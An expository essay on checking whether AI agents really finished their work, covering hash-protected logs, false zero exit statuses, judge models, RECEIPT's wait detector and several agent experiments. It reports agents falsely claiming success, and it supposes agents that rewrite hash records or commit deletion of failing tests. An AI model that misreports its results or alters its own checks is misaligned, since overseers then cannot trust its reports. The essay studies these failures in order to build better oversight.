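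Checking artifacts against recorded hashes helps little if the agent can write to the record. An agent that can edit both a table and the list of hashes can change a number in the table and replace the old hash with the new one, and every comparison will still succeed. This can happen without bad intent, for example when the agent reruns a script that regenerates both files. The usual defence is to have the harness store the record somewhere the agent can't write to.

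Each new log entry can also include the hash of the previous one. Changing an early entry then breaks every later link. Someone could hide the change by recomputing the whole log, so a copy of the latest hash has to be kept elsewhere. A signature made with a key that the agent doesn't have gives similar protection. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the descriptions of the tracing systems it covers don't report such protections. Without them, a log is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. Even a log that nobody can alter can contain false statements from the agent.

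### Three working designs

Bioinfoysis, the system for scientific data analysis that hashes its public files, makes these checks part of the run:

1. A planner writes a checklist of steps with their expected outputs.
2. The agent responsible for a step hands over its conclusion, evidence and files, labelled with the agent, the step and the version of the plan.
3. Besides confirming that the files exist, the system requires any step that involves heavy computation to show that the analysis ran, or to report numbers consistent with the requested output.
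4. Later steps accept the handover only if its label matches the current plan, which keeps out results from an abandoned one.
5. If the system can't publish a required table or figure at the end, it doesn't report the run as complete. A missing diagnostic log is only noted.

A separate audit record lists the input files, commands, tools, outputs and software environment, along with any fields the system failed to capture. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* gives an accuracy of 82.4% on a benchmark of biological data analysis. But its experiments removed the adaptive planning, memory and specialist instructions and left the file checks in place, so they don't show how much the checks contributed.

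StructureClaw also checks runs that rightly produce no artifact, for example because the building's description contradicts itself. It recognises four ways for a run to end:

- Completion means that the artifacts the request needs are available.
- Clarification means that important information is missing or ambiguous.
- Safe non-execution means that the input is invalid or inconsistent, so the analysis shouldn't go ahead.
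- Unsupported termination means that the requested software or operation isn't available.

An agent that crashed would also leave no analysis behind, so a run gets credit for holding back only if it has no analysis result, made no attempt to start one, and meets a positive requirement, such as asking for the missing load or explaining the conflict. In 50 scenarios of this kind, agents met the individual requirements for clarifying and for holding back more than 95% of the time, but only 82.6% of runs passed everything. In some scenarios, the agent must also recover and finish the work once the problem is resolved. Qin and colleagues found that keeping the files consistent through such changes was harder than stopping at the right time.

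The third design is to rerun the agent's work. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) asked agents to install a code-analysis tool, apply it to an open-source project and save the results. An agent can easily appear to succeed by printing the tool's help page or analysing a toy example. For each of the 35 tasks, the researchers built a working setup by hand beforehand and kept its logs and results as a reference evidence package. When an agent finished, they reran its setup from the agent's scripts and checked that the expected files existed, that the output mentioned paths or symbols from the right project, and that it showed signs of real analysis, such as a call graph. They then compared the output with the reference package and discussed anything suspicious.

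One general coding agent, using the DeepSeek-V3.2 model, claimed success in every run, but only 57% of its results passed this inspection. With the same model, the researchers' own agent, AnalysisAgent, claimed success in 94% of runs and passed in 91%. AnalysisAgent has a built-in judge that examines the evidence before letting it stop. In a separate single run of the benchmark, removing the judge cut verified successes from 89% to 69%.

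Wang and colleagues' survey of artifact-building systems warns that a judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges. AnalysisAgent's judge uses the same model as the agent, and replacing it with a different company's model lowered the verified rate to 80%. The difference is about three of 35 tasks, each run once, which is too few to show whether the original judge shared the agent's blind spots.

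The inspection also found a run that had been wrongly recorded as a failure. The agent had correctly found three warnings in the program curl, but an outdated status message caused it to treat its environment as failed.

The reference package can show that a real analysis took place, but not that it was thorough. Successful runs of one testing tool exercised a median of only 0.44% of the project's code, because the agents were told to keep the final analysis short.

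### A contract for a short literature review

Suppose a user wants a short review of five trials that tested whether text-message reminders increase attendance at clinic appointments, with a table of results. The trials and figures here are invented. The user writes this contract:

- The agent delivers `review.md`, `results.csv`, `extracted.csv`, the script `build.py` and a folder with the five papers.
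- The review has 600 to 900 words and four named sections. The table has five rows, with attendance percentages between 0 and 100.
- Every DOI resolves to a record with the same title, first author and year as the reference.
- Every sentence that cites a trial comes with a quoted passage. A model that sees only the sentence and the passage must judge that one supports the other.
- `extracted.csv` gives a file and page for each number. The harness stores hashes of all the files where the agent can't write.
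- In a clean folder, `build.py` turns `extracted.csv` into an identical `results.csv`.
- A person who hasn't seen the review reads the attendance figures in the five papers, and these must agree with the table.
- If the agent can't obtain a paper, it may stop and name the paper. The harness confirms that the download fails and records a justified stop, which doesn't count as completion.

The first submission is accurate throughout, but one DOI has a mistyped digit and leads nowhere.

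In the second submission, every reference is correct, but the table lists attendance with reminders in the third trial as 84%. The paper reports 84% for patients under 30 and 78% for all patients. Attendance without reminders was 71%, so the table shows a gain of 13 percentage points when the trial found 7. The review calls the 13-point gain the largest effect of the five.

| Check | Submission with the mistyped DOI | Submission with the wrong figure |
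|---|---|---|
| Output isn't empty | pass | pass |
| Expected files exist | pass | pass |
| Files parse | pass | pass |
| Schema and sections | pass | pass |
| References resolve | **fail** | pass |
| References support the claims | pass | pass |
| Hashes and logs match | pass | pass |
| Fresh run reproduces the table | pass | pass |
| Figures agree with the reference | pass | **fail** |

The wrong figure passes the support check because the agent quoted the sentence "84% attended after a reminder" and left out the paragraph's opening, which limits the figure to younger patients. A search of the paper for "84" would also find a match. The hashes match because nobody changed the figure after the agent wrote it down, and the fresh run reproduces it because `build.py` copies it from `extracted.csv`.

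Without the final comparison, this contract would reject the accurate review and accept the misleading one. The mistyped DOI is easy to fix because the harness can return the error to the agent and ask for a correction, as Bioinfoysis does with an invalid file path. The user could try to catch the wrong figure with less work by requiring `extracted.csv` to name the group of patients behind each number, much as *NumTrace* records what a figure measures. That would help only if the agent filled in the field correctly or a checker compared it with the whole page. Otherwise someone has to read ten attendance figures in five papers. Checking two of the trials at random would save more than half the work, but it would find this error only 40% of the time.

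## Measurements of exit status against what commands did

*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) measures how often commands that ask a question before acting return 0 without doing their work. It begins with the "return assumption", which is that an agent relies on every command to return within a bounded time with the requested action finished.

### Commands that ask a question

Many command-line programs stop to ask the user something, such as whether to delete a file or which passphrase to use. When an agent runs the command, the harness decides what to connect to the program's input. If the harness has closed the input, the program gets an end-of-file signal instead of an answer, and many programs then take a default. If the default is "no", the program does nothing and may return 0, since declining is a normal way for it to end.

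`rm -i` asks before deleting each file. If standard input is closed, it leaves the files in place and returns 0, the same status it returns after deleting them.

Yang and colleagues collected 158 such invocations of 77 programs in a catalogue called LITMUS. They ran each one with closed input, with an open pipe that nobody wrote to, and, outside Windows, with a simulated terminal that nobody typed in. After each run, they used a separate check to establish whether the requested action had happened. They repeated every combination three times and reported the outcome the runs agreed on.

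| Outcome when nobody answers | Closed input (156) | Open pipe (157) | Idle terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Returned a non-zero status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returned 0 without acting | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the usual confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Completed as normal | 31 | 13 | 2 |

With closed input, just over half of the invocations returned an error, which warns the agent. But 18 of the 156, or 11.5%, were false returns, meaning they returned 0 without acting. For example, `docker system prune`, which clears out unused containers and images, removed nothing. Ten of the 18 involved confirmations and five involved menus. None of the 32 invocations that wanted a password or similar credential gave a false return, probably because a password has no sensible default.

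The 12 that acted without confirmation are a different problem. `ssh-keygen`, for instance, wrote a key with an empty passphrase. The key file exists and has the right format, so an artifact check would have to try opening the key with an empty passphrase to find the fault.

Yang and colleagues chose these invocations because they prompt for input, which most commands don't do, so the 11.5% doesn't apply to commands in general. A more useful figure is the share of 0 exit statuses that were false among commands that prompt. If the unconfirmed actions and normal completions all returned 0 as well, that share was 18 of 61, or 30%.

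### How often agents meet these commands

Yang and colleagues also tested eight widely used harnesses on Linux. With no terminal attached, as when a scheduler starts the agent, seven close the input of an ordinary command. The eighth, Terminus 2, types the agent's keystrokes into a terminal that stays open. Claude Code closes the input of an ordinary command but supplies an open pipe if the command contains a here-document, a block of text embedded in the command line. So the same program might return at once in an ordinary command but hang in one that contains a here-document.

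An agent could behave like one of these programs. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, point out that in the dominant agent frameworks, a step ends when the agent reports in its output that it has finished. So an agent that needed a permission that nobody was present to grant could give up and still have its step recorded as done. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists a related fault in which a harness may handle an error internally and store the turn as "completed", which makes the history look healthy.

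The production logs in *RECEIPT* come from six developers and contain 52,953 shell calls. A time limit ended only 81 of them, and a third of those were loops that the agent had written to wait for a build or another unfinished job. The agents also issued 2,910 commands just to check whether a process was still alive. The logs give some idea of how often agents wait, but they can't be used to measure the rate of false returns, because a false return looks like any other success in a log.

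Public records of agent runs have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls waiting for input among well over two million shell calls. Such waits are rare in these records, but a harness that closes input prevents them, so the count can miss commands that would otherwise have waited.

They therefore took 123 distinct cases in which a command had waited for input from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and replayed them in the original task environments. Seventy waited again. When the input was closed, all 70 ended, and 41 returned exit status 0. Twelve of those 41 (29%) hadn't done the command's work, and six printed a failure that a pipe in the command line then masked. The 29% is very close to the share in LITMUS. The replay is better evidence than LITMUS because agents had issued these commands during tasks, though it too covers only commands that wait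 for input.

### What a false return does to the agent

A false return matters less if the agent notices it. To test whether agents do, Yang and colleagues built TRIPWIRE, a set of 25 paired tasks such as migrating a database or deleting old logs. Both versions of a task have the same instructions, but in one a small change makes a program ask a question. In the log task, the change is an alias that replaces `rm -f`, which never asks, with `rm -i`. A script that the agent never sees then checks whether the old logs are gone and the two active ones remain.

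Five models attempted the question-asking version of 15 tasks three times each, which gives 225 runs per condition:

| Condition | Tasks completed | False successes | Median time | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
| Idle terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
| Wait detected, one-line notice | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 million |
| Wait detected, full report | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

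The last row is the repair the paper is named after. RECEIPT keeps the input open and uses information from the operating system to check ten times a second what each process is waiting for. If a process waits for input for a full second while producing no output and using almost no processor time, RECEIPT interrupts it. The agent then learns which program was waiting and what it last printed, and receives a warning that any earlier effects are unverified. In LITMUS, this method detected 85% of the waits tested at a terminal and raised no false alarms on 119 ordinary commands.

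False successes fell from 34 to 9, or from 15.1% of runs to 4.0%. Resampling the tasks gives a 95% interval of 3.1 to 20.9 percentage points for the drop. Much of the drop seems to come from the information in the report, because the one-line notice used the same detection and interruption and still left 20 false successes. Runs with the report used about 80% more tokens than runs with closed input.

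Telling the agent to check its work made little difference. With closed input, one of the five models completed 33 of 45 runs and falsely claimed success in 6. With an added instruction to verify the goal before finishing, it completed 35 and falsely claimed success in 5.

The five models are open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, released in 2024, so today's best agents may well catch more of these cases. The same team wrote the tasks and the repair, but they froze the detector before writing the last ten task pairs. An agent using Terminus 2 with RECEIPT completed all ten.

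Other work supports the point that agents handle visible errors better than invisible ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) inserted faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The models treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault.

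### Other sources of false zeros

A harness can also alter the command itself. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, examined 663 logged calls in which Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows had merged pairs of backslashes. In 535 of them, the wrong action ran without a reported error. In a separate test, 13 models wrote correct `git commit` commands with quotation marks in the message, and the harness passed them through Windows PowerShell. Only 1 of 39 runs committed the intended message, and 19 ended with the agent wrongly claiming success. A commit existed in that test, so a check for a new commit would have passed. The fault lies in particular ways of launching commands. When four harnesses on Linux passed commands to the shell as a single argument, all 1,779 arrived intact.

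False zeros occurred long before AI agents. In the summer of 2005, Jacq, Salzemann and colleagues ran 72,751 jobs on a European computing grid to look for possible drug compounds. *Grid enabled virtual screening against malaria* reports a success rate of 77% according to the grid's own job status, but only 46.2% after the researchers checked the output data. They used two programs. Checking the output lowered the rate from 80.4% to 33.8% for one, largely because the server that issued its software licences kept failing, but only from 71.9% to 64.4% for the other. A rate measured on one program may therefore not be a good guide to the rate for another.

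*On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) studied automated build and test jobs at the telecommunications company TELUS. Of the jobs marked successful, developers had rerun 11% without changing the code, and over a third of those reruns came more than a day later. The rerun rate is only a rough proxy for false success, because people rerun jobs for other reasons and never rerun the failures they miss. The study also sorted 92 public reports of jobs that had failed but were marked successful. The largest group, at 28%, involved errors in handling artifacts, such as a file that the job never uploaded. Ignored non-zero exit codes made up 18%.

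Some engineers have stopped relying on exit codes altogether. *CHARIZARD* (2026), a pipeline for radio telescope data, uses software whose tasks routinely log errors but still return success. (A simulator in an experiment described later returns 0 after a fatal input error.) The pipeline reads each log, treats any error line not on a list of harmless ones as a failure, and checks that the expected files exist. This sometimes rejects a good job, which the developers accept because a needless rerun does less harm than a corrupted final image.

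### Work delivered under an error status

The opposite mistake is to record a failure after the agent has delivered the work. Terminal-Bench grades whatever a timed-out agent left behind, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the benchmark, reports that 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. A timeout is therefore good evidence of failure, but a rule that failed every timed-out run would be wrong about that 11.8%.

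An error partway through a run is weak evidence that the run failed, because agents often recover from errors. In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, 94.2% of the Claude Code runs that passed had at least one tool error, compared with 80.7% of those that didn't pass.

The Codex session that pushed two fixes and then exited with 126 shows how a false failure can affect later sessions. Bob, the AI agent that reported it, runs about 50 sessions a day and chooses the harness and model for each by Thompson sampling. This method counts each option's successes and failures. Before each session, it draws a random number for every option from a distribution based on those counts, then picks the option with the highest number. It usually picks options with good records but occasionally picks others.

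Suppose two harnesses each deliver good work in 80 of 100 sessions, but the second exits with an error after 20 of its good sessions. The selector records 80 successes for the first and 60 for the second. If it started with no preference, it would now choose the second harness roughly once in a thousand sessions. More data wouldn't help, because the labels would still be wrong at the same rate.

Bob expects this kind of drift but does not report how many sessions were mislabelled or how far the choices shifted. The post describes one session and gives a plausible account of the harm.

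### Counting commits instead

Bob's rule of accepting any session with a new commit, except after a 124, corrects the original case, but it's easy to invent sessions that it gets wrong:

| Session | Exit status | New commits | Recorded as | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes two sound fixes, then hits a shutdown error | 126 | 2 | success | yes |
| Pushes two sound fixes, then reaches the time limit | 124 | 2 | failure | no |
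| Makes an empty commit, then crashes | 1 | 1 | success | no |
| Commits the deletion of a failing test, then crashes | 1 | 1 | success | no |
| Commits a sound fix but fails to push it | 1 | 1 | success | no |
| Downloads a colleague's commits, then crashes | 1 | 3 | success | no |
| Posts a useful code review, then hits a shutdown error | 126 | 0 | failure | no |
| Does nothing and ends normally | 0 | 0 | success | no |

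The empty commit passes because Git allows a commit that changes nothing. The rule also counts commits in the agent's local copy of the repository, including ones the agent never pushed and ones it downloaded from other people. The idle session passes because the rule only changes failures into successes, so it can't correct a false success.

A stricter version would fetch the shared repository after the session, look for commits labelled with that session, and check them with tests the agent can't edit. Code reviews would need a separate check. Bob's system sensibly stores the original exit status next to the corrected one, so someone can trace a wrong correction later.

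Bob (2026) had already described the main weakness of grading sessions by their commits in *Beyond Commit Counting*, published a week before the exit-126 post. Bob called the method "wrong" because it gives no credit for reviews and teaches the system to maximise commits. The old grader had also counted some commits two or three times.

Grading by output can create false failures too. In *When Your Reinforcement Signal Lies* (2026), Bob describes two sessions that submitted real code changes for review but received the minimum grade of 0.1. Another session had overwritten the path to their logs, and the model that should have graded them had run out of quota, so the system fell back on a record with no tool calls. Its monitoring did not detect the error because it only checked whether each session had a grade, and both did.

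*818 Sessions Penalized for Doing Nothing Wrong* (2026), from the same blog, describes monitoring sessions that looked for work, found none and stopped. The grader treated them like sessions that had tried and failed to produce something, and the selector began to avoid monitoring. The fix gives such sessions a higher minimum grade if they end without errors. The title probably overstates the problem. A session that ran its checks and found nothing would have scored 0.25, but the 818 averaged 0.14, so many of them must have run no tools or had errors.

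### False failures as training data

Bob's selector only chooses between existing agents. Reinforcement learning uses each run's score to change the model itself, so a run wrongly scored as a failure trains the model to avoid something that worked.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) followed 13 training runs and found that infrastructure problems left about 0.05% to 0.10% of results inconclusive on average. Even small rates add up when one program has to pass many tests. If each test had a 0.2% chance of failing for outside reasons, a correct program checked on 50 tests would have a 9.5% chance of at least one such failure. The study's training system avoids one kind of false failure by not recording a timeout when a local rerun shows that the program was correct.

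*Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other agents, includes a case where a model performed much worse after training on bad labels. One agent's setup cancelled 224 of its 455 trial runs because its components used mismatched identifiers. The agent then trained a model on 72 recorded runs, including 26 cancelled runs labelled with a reward of zero. The trained model solved 9 of 100 software tasks, compared with 33 before training. The training text also lacked tool outputs, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the labels.

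*SWE-Master* (2026) excludes any training run whose container, the isolated environment for the task, failed to start. This is safe because the model hasn't acted yet and can't have caused the failure. Excluding every run with a non-zero exit status would go too far, because it would also discard crashes that the model's own code caused.

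## An experiment with artifact-valid completion as its main outcome

Researchers can judge every run in an experiment by its artifacts alone, rather than count how often exit status misleads. Zhou and Chan did this with ADEMA, a system in which several language-model agents take turns on a long task. Of their 60 runs, 59 produced valid artifacts. This result is hard to use because nearly every version of the system got a perfect score and the paper doesn't report how the same runs would have done by exit status.

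### How ADEMA works

After each agent's contribution, a controller scores the progress, updates a list of milestones and sets the next direction. It also keeps a table of hypotheses labelled proposed, validating, proven or disproven, so that a reviewer can see which ideas the agents had settled. Four features matter for the experiment:

- Checkpoints save the controller's state and the task's folder, so that an interrupted run can continue from where it stopped.
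- Two evaluators, based on models from different families, score each round, and the controller merges their scores.
- Segment summaries condense earlier rounds once the history grows long.
- The system saves both a raw and a formatted final version of its work. It checks syntax or compilation at the end and can fall back on a safer raw version.

Zhou and Chan designed ADEMA to preserve its working state and artifacts through long runs and interruptions. They chose artifact-valid completion as the main outcome because exit status doesn't show whether either was preserved. This is reasonable, since a process can survive an interruption and still lose the draft it was working on.

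But ADEMA's own controller decides whether a run is valid, so the check isn't independent of the system under test. The fallback also makes the verdict harder to interpret, since a run with a broken formatted file may still count as valid because of its raw file. The main paper doesn't state the exact conditions for validity.

### Sixty runs and one failure

The experiment compared five versions of the system: the full one, a single model, and three versions that each lacked one feature. Each version attempted four scenarios: writing code, reviewing literature, recovering from an interruption, and a heavily constrained reasoning task about compliance in Latin America. Each version ran every scenario with three random seeds, for a total of 12 runs per version.

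| Version | Valid runs | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 12 of 12 | 916 s | 774 s |
| Single model | 12 of 12 | 292 s | 296 s |
| No checkpoints | 11 of 12 | 878 s | 820 s |
| One evaluator instead of two | 12 of 12 | 1,119 s | 1,057 s |
| No segment summaries | 12 of 12 | 794 s | 696 s |

The one invalid run came from the version without checkpoints, in the interruption scenario. Zhou and Chan conclude that checkpointing is the only "completion-critical" feature. That's a strong term, given that the other two interruption runs without checkpoints produced valid artifacts.

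The full system took about three times as long as the single model to reach the same score. Zhou and Chan see the extra time as a tradeoff for runs that people can inspect and resume, and attribute it to bookkeeping, the two evaluators, saving state and assembling artifacts. The timings only partly fit this account, because removing an evaluator made the runs slower. Agents may stray from the task more with one evaluator, or times may vary a lot between runs, but the paper gives no measure of that variation.

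The single model also produced the same average number of raw files, final files, reports and checkpoints as the full system. Its checkpoints suggest that it ran inside ADEMA's harness, which might explain how it coped with the interruptions. If it did, the comparison doesn't show how a single model would perform without the harness.

### How much one failure can show

One failure in 12 runs is statistically indistinguishable from none in 12. If checkpoints made no difference, a single failure among the 24 runs would fall in the group without checkpoints half the time. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. The exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.2% to 38% without checkpoints and 0% to 26% for the full system.

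The textbook formula for the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* runs, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would hide this uncertainty. With 12 successes in 12 runs, *p* is 1 and the standard error is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such methods usually understate uncertainty badly in small evaluations, and they recommend alternatives.

Zhou and Chan's best defence is that the failure occurred where their design predicts one, among the three interruption runs without checkpoints. If a single failure were equally likely in all 60 runs, it would fall among those three only 5% of the time. But interruptions probably make the task harder for every version, and among the 15 interruption runs alone, the chance is 20%. That is weak evidence that a program that saves its state recovers better than one that doesn't, which most engineers would believe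 without an experiment.

Three seeds per scenario are too few for agents, because their results vary a lot between identical attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation over 60,000 runs of coding agents. One agent solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Setting the models' sampling randomness to zero didn't make the runs repeatable.

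If an interrupted run without checkpoints succeeds two times in three, then all three new seeds would succeed about 30% of the time, and the experiment could easily have ended with 60 valid runs and no finding about checkpoints. Even if all three of those runs had failed, that wouldn't have settled much, because comparing 3 failures in 12 runs with none in 12 gives a p-value of 0.22.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how many runs an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size. Here it supports a smaller, narrower experiment. Twenty interrupted runs with checkpoints and twenty without would give about an 85% chance of detecting a drop from 100% to two-thirds. This design needs 40 runs instead of 60, but it would test only the effect of checkpoints.

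### The completeness score

Zhou and Chan also tested a feature that lets the controller replace an agent whose contributions stay weak. They made two runs with the feature and two without. The controller used it in only one run, making three replacements. The runs with the feature used 7% fewer tokens on average and had slightly higher evaluator scores (8.40 against 8.36), but these differences are far too small to interpret with two runs on each side.

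All four runs were valid, so Zhou and Chan looked more closely at the files with a Final Artifact Completeness Proxy. This score has four parts:

- whether a final file is present
- whether both a raw and a final file are present
- what share of the required sections the artifact covers
- whether the trace, the record of the run's rounds, is intact

All four runs scored 1.00. The paper doesn't state how much each part counts, but an invented example with equal weights shows how the score behaves. Suppose a run delivers a final report with six of its seven required sections and an intact trace, but no raw file. Its score is

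(1 + 0 + 6/7 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.71.

The parts of the score overlap, so a run loses a quarter of the score for a missing raw file but half for a missing final file, which also leaves the pair incomplete. That seems sensible, since the final file is the one the user wants.

Suppose another run delivers both files, all seven sections and an intact trace, but every statement in the report is false. Its score is (1 + 1 + 7/7 + 1) / 4 = 1.00. If the six-section report were accurate, it would be more useful but score lower.

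Zhou and Chan acknowledge this limit, writing that their proxies "do not by themselves establish factual correctness, domain optimality, or semantic sufficiency." They also define ratings for factual consistency, adherence to instructions and coherence, but give no results for them because that would have required new runs. These ratings would have been the most useful addition to the paper, since they come closest to measuring whether the reports were right.

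Zhou and Chan also report a second measure of completeness for the four runs, "delivery", which averaged 94.0% without the replacement feature and 93.5% with it. They don't explain how a run can fall short on delivery and still score 1.00 for completeness.

### A measure at its ceiling

When every system gets full marks, the measure can't rank them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, offer a way to gauge the severity of this problem. They call a test case degenerate for a group of systems if all pass it or all fail it. The number of remaining cases is the comparison's effective size.

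They applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues for agents to fix. Across all 134 submissions, 94% of the issues were solved by some submissions but not by others. The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 issues and all failed the same 51, which left 164 on which they differed. The top two differed on only 36.

ADEMA's matrix has 12 cases, one for each combination of scenario and seed. All five versions passed 11 of them, so the effective size, meaning the number of cases that can show a difference, is one. It is zero for comparing the full system with the single model, because their results matched on all 12 cases. Running more seeds of the same tasks would mostly add cases that every version passes.

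Whether scores hit a ceiling depends on both the tasks and the systems being compared. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues couldn't statistically separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty systems. On a larger set of 2,294 issues, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, they separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. An experiment like Zhou and Chan's would therefore benefit from tasks hard enough that some versions fail them.

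Ceilings are common in AI evaluation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest any model has reached. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. They note that saturation isn't always bad, because on a valid benchmark it can mean models have solved the task.

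On that reading, producing the right set of files is easy in ADEMA's tasks, and a single model can do it in a third of the time. A user who only needs the files could use much less computing with the single model. But a user probably also wants a good report, and artifact validity doesn't show whether the full system writes better ones.

Zhou and Chan's graded scores do vary between versions. In a separate test on code, the full method scored 8.00 and 7.93, while versions without one or two of its features scored between 6.92 and 7.63. In a test on analysis, the full method scored 7.60 and 7.30, below the 8.30 of a comparison method based on Google's Gemini. These scores are more informative than uniformly perfect marks, but they come from ratings of innovation, logic, focus and completeness, so a wrong answer could still score well.

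A stricter artifact check can also keep scores below the maximum, as it did when Qin and colleagues compared agents' engineering models with a reference. ADEMA's scenarios have no such reference. Building one for a literature review would take a lot of work, though a set of hidden tests might be enough for the coding task.

In one comparison, the artifact counts differed sharply. AutoGen, a framework in which agents work by conversation, finished in about 131 seconds but left no checkpoints, executable files or documentation, and it resumed none of three crashed runs. Zhou and Chan rightly warn against treating this as a fair comparison, and they leave for future work a test in which both systems must produce the same outputs. Until someone runs that test, AutoGen's poor results may only reflect that nobody had set it up to save those files.

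### The missing comparison with exit status

An experiment can show that artifact-valid completion improves on exit status only if it records both for every run and counts the disagreements. *LegacyWorld* (2026) has a table comparing the status that agents report with the verified state they leave behind. Zhou and Chan's main paper has no similar table for exit status. Their methods section lists success rate and artifact-valid completion separately, but the results for the 60 runs give only one rate. Zhou and Chan describe a supplement with row-level tables but don't mention exit statuses among its contents.

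The totals of 59 valid runs and one invalid run fit very different stories about exit status. Here are three invented ones:

| What exit status did | Valid, status 0 | Valid, error | Invalid, status 0 | Invalid, error | Successes by exit status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the artifacts | 59 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 59 of 60 |
| Hid the one failure | 59 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 of 60 |
| Rejected delivered work | 49 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 49 of 60 |

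Checking the files added nothing in this experiment if exit status agreed with the artifacts in every run, but it corrected ten false failures if exit status rejected delivered work. Zhou and Chan argue well for their measure, and their argument resembles the theoretical one about checking results at the endpoint, but their data can't show what exit status would have missed.

Publishing the exit statuses could reveal at most one run wrongly counted as a success, because only one run in the matrix was invalid. It could reveal far more false failures, most likely among the interrupted runs. When a run is interrupted, ADEMA saves a checkpoint and "exits safely", but the paper doesn't specify the exit status. A later process then finishes the job and returns its own status.

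In a demonstration of this recovery, ADEMA produced a full set of artifacts after two attempts and one restart by a watchdog, a program that restarts a run if it stops. A monitor that read only the interrupted process's exit status would have recorded a failure if that status was an error, even though the run later delivered everything. If the status was 0, the monitor would have recorded a success before the work was finished.

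## A randomized test of enforced checks on research agents

Zhou and Chan had no reference answers for their tasks, so they couldn't tell whether a valid report was also right. Jihan Kim, who studies porous materials at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, ran an experiment with an answer key between 29 August and 1 September 2026. Kim gave sixteen research agents the same problem, forced half of them to check their work, and scored all sixteen against the key, which they never saw. The checks changed how the agents worked, but nearly every agent in both groups gave the same wrong answer.

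### The task

Metal-organic frameworks are crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms into a porous scaffold. Gas collects in the pores, so these materials might one day store methane as vehicle fuel. A good material has to release its gas as well as hold it, so Kim scored each one by its deliverable capacity, the methane it holds at 65 bar minus the methane left at 5.8 bar. The unit is cubic centimetres of methane, at standard temperature and pressure, per cubic centimetre of material. Kim took 190 to 200 as the range of credible capacities for the best materials, based on published work.

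Researchers can estimate this figure without making the material. A program called RASPA reads a file with the position of every atom in the crystal, then repeatedly tries to add, remove or move methane molecules at random. It accepts or rejects each change based on how it affects the energy, and the average number of molecules gives the loading at that pressure.

The agents had to find the best material in a fixed set of 12,499 crystal files. The files came from *CoRE MOF DB* (Zhao, Brabson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of published crystal structures prepared for simulation. Simulating every file would have taken an estimated 22,873 hours of processor time. Each agent got 1,610 hours, about 7% of that, along with $280 of model usage and a week.

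### Defects in the trial phase

Before the main experiment, Kim ran two agents for 65.5 hours to test the equipment. This exposed more than a dozen defects of one form, in which a success signal referred to the wrong object:

- RASPA can return exit status 0 after a fatal error in its input, which adds a scientific simulator to the false returns already described.
- The script that set up the agents' folders would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that it had verified it.
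- Nobody had tried the watchdog on a live process.
- The module for submitting simulation jobs had never run.

Kim responded with a standing rule to judge success by the artifact produced, so a simulation counted as successful only if the expected output files existed. Following the same rule, Kim had the monitoring software check whether each session's transcript was growing, because heartbeat files and modification times could suggest activity in a session that was blocked or dead.

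Some failures had ordinary causes. The computing cluster printed its file-verification messages in Korean, so a check that looked for English text failed silently. One trial agent lost 39.2 hours because nobody answered a dialog about an account limit.

These defects are good practical evidence for looking at artifacts, because each could have spoiled an expensive experiment while the equipment appeared to work. They don't show how often such signals mislead, because Kim didn't count the accurate ones.

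### Sixteen agents, seven requirements

Each agent in the main experiment was a separate Claude Code session running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Kim told all of them to investigate suspicious results and to prefer a correct negative conclusion to an inflated record. Eight randomly chosen agents also received seven enforceable requirements, including sanity checks on structures, blinded audits of a sample of them, and a fresh run that reproduced the headline value. The other eight received the same scientific norms without enforcement.

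Kim fixed the instructions, group assignments, scoring rules and analysis plan before launch, and published a hash of them so that others could detect later changes. The agents didn't know that other agents existed.

| | Checked agents (8) | Unchecked agents (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that reproduced their headline value in a fresh run | 8 | 1 |
| Verification acts, all agents combined | 19 | 9 |
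| Exploratory acts, all agents combined | 10 | 17 |
| Modified crystal structures built, all agents combined | 46 | 2,207 |

The difference in reproduction is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But the checked agents were required to do the reproduction, so the result mainly measures compliance. Still, only one agent in eight did it without being required to. Yang and colleagues likewise found that merely telling an agent to verify its goal made little difference.

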